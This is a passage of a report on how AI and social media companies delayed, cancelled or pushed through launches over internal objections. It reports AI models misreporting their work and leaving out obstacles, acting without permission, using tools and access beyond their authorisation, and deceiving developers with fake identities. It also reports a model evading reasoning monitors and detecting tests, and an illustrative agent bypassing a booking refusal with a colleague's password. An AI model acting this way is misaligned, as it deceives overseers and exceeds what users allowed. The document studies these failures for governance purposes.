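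| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Directors of the Irish subsidiary | Oversees, with no stated power to halt | Not stated | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, for EU purposes |
| Ordinary product review | Not stated | Approves model behavior, but OpenAI hasn't named who can refuse | Not stated | Tone, flattery, emotional reliance and other everyday behavior |

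## AI releases that were delayed or cancelled after objections

In 2026, OpenAI postponed a ChatGPT feature, slowed the release of one model and canceled another. People objected to all three, but most of them had test results to support their objections, unlike the testers of HH.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic conversations. He hadn't warned his employees, and only hours earlier OpenAI had introduced a council to advise it on well-being and AI. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, he also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

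The council's members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026. They argued that erotica written by a chatbot could make people emotionally dependent on it, and that minors would inevitably get around the protections. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

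OpenAI nevertheless postponed the launch indefinitely in early March. It said it wanted to focus on other products first, and also cited internal concerns and technical problems. Employees had worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios involving child sexual abuse or a lack of consent.

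The age check was also a problem because it had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would let about 12 million of them through. An error rate of 1% would still let through about a million, though many of them would never look for erotic chats.

The council's vote probably didn't stop the launch of adult mode by itself, since OpenAI kept working on the feature after hearing the objection. Problems with the age check, along with the company's other priorities, seem a better explanation for the delay. The age check problems put a number that any parent could understand on one of the council's two objections. The other objection, about dependence, is much harder to test before a launch, and OpenAI could fix the age check without addressing it. When OpenAI postponed adult mode, it said the feature was still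 coming. If it solves the technical problems, the council will still have no power to enforce the unanimous opinion it held in January.

### The GPT-6 Astra slowdown

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

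OpenAI had strong reasons to release Astra quickly. It was planning to go public, and the Financial Times reported the eventual launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic wasn't stopping either, and said that same month that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed.

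The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards for a model this good at hacking, so nobody had to persuade Altman that this was a reason to wait. The attack on Hugging Face in July must have made waiting easier to accept. After it, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Staff may also have had some influence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. Employees who can't veto a launch can still threaten to resign over it, and the threat is more effective when their skills are scarce.

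OpenAI used the delay to find out how dangerous Astra was. The model had a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but its training data may have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser, and it found a way to run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a certain file. After these results, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

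OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test reused the hardest tasks from the exercise in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. It measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

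OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited number of organizations. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a program to prove that a security flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got access to those abilities, and OpenAI planned to give access to more people who defend computer systems.

A partial release like this is often better than launching the whole product or canceling it, since most customers don't need the dangerous function. But it works only if the company can separate the fault from the rest of the product. HH's flattery could turn up in any conversation, so OpenAI had no single function to switch off.

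The delay lasted only weeks, and the improved tests still missed a problem. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", but on September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

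OpenAI's account of the slowdown uses "we" for the company throughout and doesn't mention the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Altman, who has the final say under the published rules, publicly defended the pause, but the account doesn't show whether anyone had to persuade him.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day of the institute's report, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* and called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing difficult tasks without help.

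Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and the model had done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas compared with GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

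The second fault was closely related to the model's strengths. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*). Suppose a customer asks Acme's AI agent to book a meeting room, and the booking system refuses because she isn't allowed to use that room. A lazy agent would give up, but a persistent one might find a colleague's saved password and book the room anyway.

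If Acme's launch metric is the share of tasks finished, the persistent agent scores better. The customer may also give it a thumbs-up, especially if the agent tells her only that the room is booked. So an A/B test could easily have favored GPT-6.1 Astra, as one had favored HH. But in September 2026, unlike with HH, OpenAI had tests for the faults that worried its researchers.

OpenAI doesn't always stop a launch over a regression, and it released GPT-5.1 Instant despite one. Acting on the bad scores was easier this time, partly because OpenAI was delaying its public offering and Altman had joined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for slower AI development. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported their call on September 12.

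About ten days later, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Launching a model the following month that was worse at asking permission would have been very awkward. OpenAI also already had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

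Canceling still hurt OpenAI. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic, and the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) responds to the suspicion that the company only wanted publicity by pointing out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely. The researchers' concerns and the test scores probably made OpenAI consider canceling, and the events of that month made it easier to go through with it. It is hard to say whether the same scores would have stopped a launch in a quieter year.

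Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it. She may have refused to approve the model, or she may have advised Altman and then spoken for the company. Giving OpenAI's head of safety systems a real veto would be a much bigger change than canceling one model, because the veto would still apply when circumstances were less favorable.

### The model that replaced it

OpenAI planned to keep building on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Customers therefore got a new flagship two to seven weeks later than they would have without the cancellation. The Associated Press's description of the September decision as a delay now looks fair.

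The new model still had some trouble with honesty. In OpenAI's published tests, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds a lot like the first of the two faults in GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder. Without comparable scores for all three models, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted a smaller amount of it.

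GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He has a point, since if a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a company that relies on tests to stop launches will stop fewer of them. Its researchers will then need to rely more on judgment.

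Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but shouldn't have been the one to decide. A private company has an interest in having the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three weeks later.

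### Requests from directors and from the government

Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 about two delays that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested. Those delays must have concerned releases other than Astra, because the decisions about Astra came months later.

A request from this committee should influence OpenAI's managers more than the well-being council's vote, because they know the committee can halt a release if they refuse. The number of requests, however, is a poor measure of the committee's independence. If the safety staff already wanted more time, the directors may only have confirmed a delay that would have happened anyway. But if Altman wanted to launch and the directors made him wait, the testimony would be the best evidence so far that part-time directors can stop a product that management wants.

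In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). As of August, the federal process for reviewing models was voluntary. A company can refuse a voluntary request, but it might hesitate to refuse a government that can regulate it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI informed the administration about the August slowdown without being required to.

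### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic has also restricted a release because of a model's hacking ability. In June 2026, it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Like GPT-6 Astra, this version lacked some of the abilities that had caused concern. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch.

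But in February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a stronger commitment, which was to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That argument is reasonable if the others would continue. However, OpenAI did pause some of its work six months later, and neither company stopped altogether.

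A promise to pause at a certain test result acts as a veto, so the safety staff don't have to win a debate with the product team in the week of a launch. For the same reason, a company racing its competitors might not want to be bound by such a promise.

Most public information about stopped launches concerns OpenAI, but OpenAI may not stop more launches than Google or Microsoft. If either of those companies dropped a model before announcing it, customers wouldn't know to ask about it. OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 became news partly because the launch was only days or weeks away.

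### Doubts about models with no launch date

Some employees now object well before a launch. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

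OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. It is hard to know how much pressure the two companies are under, because "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the models involved were still in testing, so a veto over public launches would have come too late to prevent it. Anyone who wants to stop such accidents needs some authority over training and internal use, where there may be no launch review.

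### Has an impression ever been enough?

No company is publicly known to have held back an AI model because it felt wrong to testers when users preferred it in an A/B test and no other measurement supported the testers. Adult mode comes closest, since the council relied mostly on its judgment. But the case for launching it seems to have rested on Altman's expectations and his views about adults' freedom rather than on an A/B test, and measurements of the age check gave OpenAI a reason to wait.

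Such cases may still exist. A company that drops one of four candidate versions after a vibe check has no reason to announce it. OpenAI has some reason to publish an example, because a single documented case would make its promise about qualitative signals more believable. But publishing one would be awkward, since the company would be admitting that it had rejected a version its users liked, and it couldn't prove that the testers had been right.

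Testers' impressions may also stop launches, but only after someone has run a test to confirm them, so the public never hears about the impressions. A researcher trying out GPT-6.1 Astra might have noticed that it did things she hadn't asked for, then run a test to see how often. If so, OpenAI took the time to check a tester's suspicion before deciding on GPT-6.1, which it hadn't done for HH.

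## How release reviews at AI companies have been bypassed, overruled or weakened

OpenAI let the researchers who doubted GPT-6.1 Astra test it before any customer used it, and acted on the results. Other models have reached users before reviewers approved them, or despite a warning. Some of the evidence about these cases is sworn testimony, but much of it comes from unnamed insiders or from people in a dispute with the company.

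### A test in India without the safety board's approval

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through Bing without the board's approval. They didn't know they were using GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release publicly until the following March. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. The article summarizes a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

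Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The claim that Microsoft ran the tests without approval still rests on the reporters' interviews and documents.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam Online reported that the company's leadership didn't hear about it at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless more junior staff gave the advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

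Microsoft already had the model and the users, so it could run the test without the safety board's cooperation. The board could refuse approval, but that would stop the test only if Microsoft chose to wait.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and relies on insiders' accounts.

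Even if Altman made an honest mistake, the directors would have had no reason to ask about approvals they thought the company already had.

In 2026, Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she wasn't a neutral witness. She objected only to the lack of communication and didn't say that the directors should have had a veto over the release.

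### An exemption that the lawyers may not have granted

The same lawsuit produced sworn testimony about a dispute over whether a model needed a review. On May 6, 2026, the court in Oakland, California, watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, and had the safety board review the model anyway.

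The review took place, but it depended on Murati being senior enough to question what the chief executive had told her. A junior engineer who hears from the boss that the lawyers have cleared a launch will probably go ahead without checking.

Murati was describing her own conversation and could have been charged with perjury for lying, so her evidence is stronger than an anonymous report. It still can't show whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood the lawyers. She had other grievances, saying he set executives against one another and undermined her, and she now runs her own AI company. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay when the board removed him in 2023, so she is harder to dismiss as an enemy.

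Altman testified six days after the court saw her deposition. He disputed testimony that had portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. His denial was general and didn't cover what the lawyers had told him.

Musk appears to have lost the case. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* (2026) described a June ruling against his company xAI as his second defeat by OpenAI in a month. The outcome is little evidence of who was right about the exemption, because Musk sued over OpenAI's charitable purpose rather than its safety reviews.

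Going through the board didn't guarantee a rigorous review either. In her deposition, Toner said the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial. Toner thought making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test their safety. Exempting a model from even a poor review is still a loss, because the review requires someone to look at the model and take responsibility for a conclusion.

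### OpenAI's warning about the Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks, including the model's inconsistencies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

The chatbot soon told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) found that people in India appear to have had similar experiences months earlier, and that one of them had reported the chatbot's behavior in November 2022. That person may not have been using GPT-4, but Microsoft had received a complaint about its chatbot more than two months before the launch.

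Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it, with researchers, policy experts and engineers working together to study the potential harms. Semafor, which quoted him, also noted that Microsoft had published a 27-page document the year before on how it would apply its responsible AI principles. Microsoft also took the sensible precaution of opening the chatbot to a limited set of users first.

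OpenAI had no say in the launch. It had built the model and presumably knew its faults best, but Microsoft treated its warning as advice. OpenAI also had a competing product, ChatGPT, so Microsoft's managers could easily have suspected that the warning was partly commercial. Reviewers inside a company are less likely to be suspected of commercial motives, though colleagues may suspect them of others, such as defending their own team's importance.

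### Too little time to test GPT-4o

A company can review a product but leave too little time for the review. In spring 2024, a year before the flattering update, OpenAI was getting ready to launch the original GPT-4o. An OpenAI representative later acknowledged that he had expected the schedule for safety tests to be tight. In April, he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed on a "fallback plan". If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that its Preparedness team had already tested. That team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes.

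The team started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had human evaluators in several cities ready to begin, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative insisted that it had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal. This account comes from the company, which was defending the process, but the details make it more convincing than a bare assurance.

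The fallback plan was a good idea because the testers could reject the new version without making OpenAI cancel the launch. However, OpenAI would use the plan only if the tests found something, and short tests find less. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that testers see the fault at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it in 3,000 conversations but only a 39% chance in 500. A team with a sixth of the time would therefore probably miss the fault and write a reassuring report.

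### Whether OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before the team was disbanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, and different people were now responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. CTech also reported that preparedness work would continue.

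OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but the Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

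Both sides describe specialists who are each responsible for one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those people still amount to a team. The answer could affect a release. Suppose Acme's biologist and its security expert each think that a new model is just about acceptable. Someone who sees both reports might decide that the two risks together are unacceptable, or notice that both experts relied on the same doubtful test. If OpenAI's specialists do all report to Jain, she can be that person.

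There is also a reasonable argument for spreading the work across teams. The Next Web points out that warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers learn about problems sooner. But those specialists may depend on managers who want to ship the model.

OpenAI's later decisions are some evidence that it could still stop a release. After the reported reorganization, it slowed GPT-6 Astra in August and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though public scrutiny was unusually intense in those months. The Safety Advisory Group also formally kept its advisory role.

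Turnover among OpenAI's safety staff may matter more than the organization chart. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. According to The Next Web, Preparedness was the third safety group OpenAI had broken up, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Like Acme's trusted senior tester, the people who left may have had influence that their successors will have to earn.

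Outsiders also have trouble checking whether reviews take place. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused it of failing to do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a court finding, and OpenAI could have assessed the risks without publishing the results.

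### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang the week before. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

The researchers had posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups the previous day. Korbak wrote separately that the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken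 care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say what the three researchers had shared, or with whom, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

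Neither side spoke under oath, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the information was. OpenAI had good reason to be strict about secrets a few months after a serious security failure, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to break reasonable rules. But a company can enforce a confidentiality rule selectively, against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To judge whether OpenAI did that, outsiders would need to know how it had treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety.

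Neither account suggests that the three had tried to stop a particular release or had the power to do so. The firings affect release decisions mainly by influencing the people who stayed. The researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff and the public about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Their former colleagues know that a conversation with an outside evaluator can get them fired. Unless OpenAI has told them more than it told the public, they don't know what would make it a firing offense, so a cautious person would say less.

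Outside evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look, so it would be a particular problem for them if staff said less. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company. The following month, OpenAI named METR among four organizations that would assess its models and monitoring, so it hadn't rejected outside evaluation altogether. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October also asked him to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin, but their letter couldn't oblige him to.

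## Disputes over engagement metrics at Facebook, Instagram and Google Search

People inside Facebook and Google argued over usage metrics long before AI companies launched chatbots. Lawsuits and leaks have since revealed some of those disputes, often including which executive made the decision, a detail OpenAI has rarely disclosed about its own launches. In some cases, as with GPT-4o, staff had only their judgment to set against a metric, while in others both sides had numbers.

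### News Feed and the users who hated it

Early on September 5, 2006, Facebook launched News Feed, a running list of friends' recent activity on the site. Until then, users had to visit a friend's profile to see this. By the next day, the largest protest group had 284,000 members, according to Teller, who covered the revolt for the Harvard Crimson. That was about 3% of Facebook's 9 million users. According to domain-b's *One million threatened to quit Facebook when News Feed appeared* (2016), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later recalled that about a million people had joined a group that threatened to quit.

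The team had worked on News Feed for nine months and now debated whether to shut it down. But overall engagement had doubled, according to Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*. Facebook kept the feed, presumably on Zuckerberg's decision, and he wrote to users that his staff had been "coding nonstop for two days" to give them better privacy controls. In the letter, which the Pepperdine Graphic quoted, he also thanked the protesters and noted that News Feed had helped their groups grow by telling people when their friends joined one.

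The doubling is weaker evidence than an A/B test would have been. Facebook seems to have launched the feature to everyone at once, so there was no group without it to compare against. Many users were students starting a new term, who might have used the site more anyway. Joining a group called "I hate news feed" presumably counted as engagement too. Still, a doubling is a large increase for these factors alone to explain, and people who really meant to leave would have used Facebook less.

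This is a good case for trusting what people do over what they say they will do. Higher usage didn't resolve the privacy complaint, though, since someone can use a site more and still dislike how much it reveals. Facebook dealt with that complaint by changing the product.

### Posts that were "bad for the world"

By 2020, Facebook could measure some objections to its feed. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments that began with a survey asking users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Facebook found that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had a large audience. Staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down in the feed.

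The model reduced the objectionable content people saw, as the team wanted, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a session, and executives watch the number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary. It then tried a version that covered more posts but pushed each of them down less. This left more of the bad posts in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this weaker version, though Roose and colleagues don't identify who made the decision.

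In Spotify's terms, sessions were a guardrail with a margin of roughly zero. Outsiders can't tell whether that was too strict because the size of the drop isn't public. It is also unclear why people came back less. The feed may have been duller, or less of it may have provoked them into checking for replies.

A Facebook spokesman said that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, but the team's summary was about sessions rather than time spent, and "solely" still allows time spent to be one of the reasons. He also said that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over the decisions.

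Facebook staff also proposed a feature called "correct the record", which would have told users that they had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed it because they feared that the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared false stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, who ran the division that proposed such measures, disputed this and said the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped. If the two people were right, Facebook was willing to let executives stop a launch because of a political effect they feared but had not measured.

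### "Meaningful social interactions"

These experiments tried to improve a feed that was itself the result of an objection. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage contact between friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for people. He warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used leaked documents to show that the company had another reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

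Facebook measured success with a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. The company then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would score 610, even if all the comments were angry.

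Tests in August 2018 found that time spent on Facebook had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the change had worked by two measures, since the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

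Some of these people had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, and a political party that runs attack posts would rather not be blamed for them. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But Facebook's researchers, using their own data, reached a conclusion similar to the critics'. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

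In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that had traveled through long chains of reshares. His colleagues later focused on a part of the ranking formula that boosted posts that people further down the chain were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for posts about health and civic issues reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

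Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that he was open to testing this but didn't think Facebook could "go broad", and that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, more than a year later, the company announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the executive in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits.

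Stepanov's memo is a secondhand record of what Zuckerberg said, and it doesn't define a material tradeoff. In his 2018 announcement, Zuckerberg was willing to lose some time spent for the sake of people's well-being. The condition in the memo suggests that two years later he wasn't willing to lose much of the score that was supposed to represent that well-being.

### Cosmetic-surgery filters on Instagram

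The objectors in the dispute over Instagram's filters had no metric to support their case. In 2019, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was discussing with colleagues whether to lift a ban on filters that imitated the effects of plastic surgery. The policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered data on possible harm to teenage girls, according to The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026). Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs, wrote that if the company lifted the ban it would "rightly" be accused of "putting growth over responsibility".

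Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, wanted to make the ban permanent. Mosseri and Zuckerberg preferred to allow the filters but keep them out of Instagram's recommendations, and that became the policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the parent company, now called Meta, also decided not to make such filters itself.

Much of this came out in early 2026 in Los Angeles, at the trial of a lawsuit by a young woman who said social media had harmed her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, pointed out that Meta had consulted 18 outside experts about the filters and that all of them had raised concerns. Zuckerberg testified that he hadn't seen enough evidence of harm and had a "high bar" for blocking tools that would limit people's expression, according to Education Week (2026). He had called removing the filters "paternalistic". Under questioning, he described letting people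 use them without recommending them as "the balance we came to", according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

The company's staff had given stronger warnings than the testimony might suggest. Instagram's then head of policy pleaded with Zuckerberg to disable the filters, writing that the company was talking about "actively encouraging young girls" into body dysmorphia, an obsession with flaws in one's appearance. ABC7 Chicago found her email in a lawsuit by Massachusetts. In another case, a former Meta executive in charge of "responsible innovation" told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had "iced out" her concerns about the filters, in the words of Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She also said that Meta's employees generally meant well about users' safety.

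More than 30 states alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Zuckerberg had "vetoed" the proposed ban, according to Fortune (2023). If so, the people who objected to the product had to persuade Zuckerberg, who wanted it available and had the power to overrule them.

The two sides also disagreed about who had to provide evidence. The well-being team wanted to keep the ban until the company had data on the harm, much as Spotify's test for guardrails requires the people who want to launch to rule out serious damage. Zuckerberg wanted evidence of harm before he would restrict anything. Because there was little data either way, the choice between these rules determined whether the filters would be allowed. The ban would also have made the data harder to get, since researchers can't easily study the effects of filters that Instagram users aren't allowed to use. An experiment that gave the filters to randomly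 chosen teenage girls would have raised ethical problems.

Zuckerberg did have a case. Mosseri testified that the company had tried to allow only effects that people could create with makeup, but "had trouble defining that line", as quoted by Rolling Stone India. A rule that nobody can apply consistently will block some harmless filters. The 18 experts were also predicting likely harm, and people often get such predictions wrong. But the experts all agreed, several of the company's own teams agreed with them, and little seems to have been lost by waiting for more data. No published usage figure for the filters shows otherwise.

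Meta shut down all third-party augmented reality filters in January 2025, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Mosseri's testimony. The company may have had unrelated reasons, so the shutdown isn't much of a victory for the objectors.

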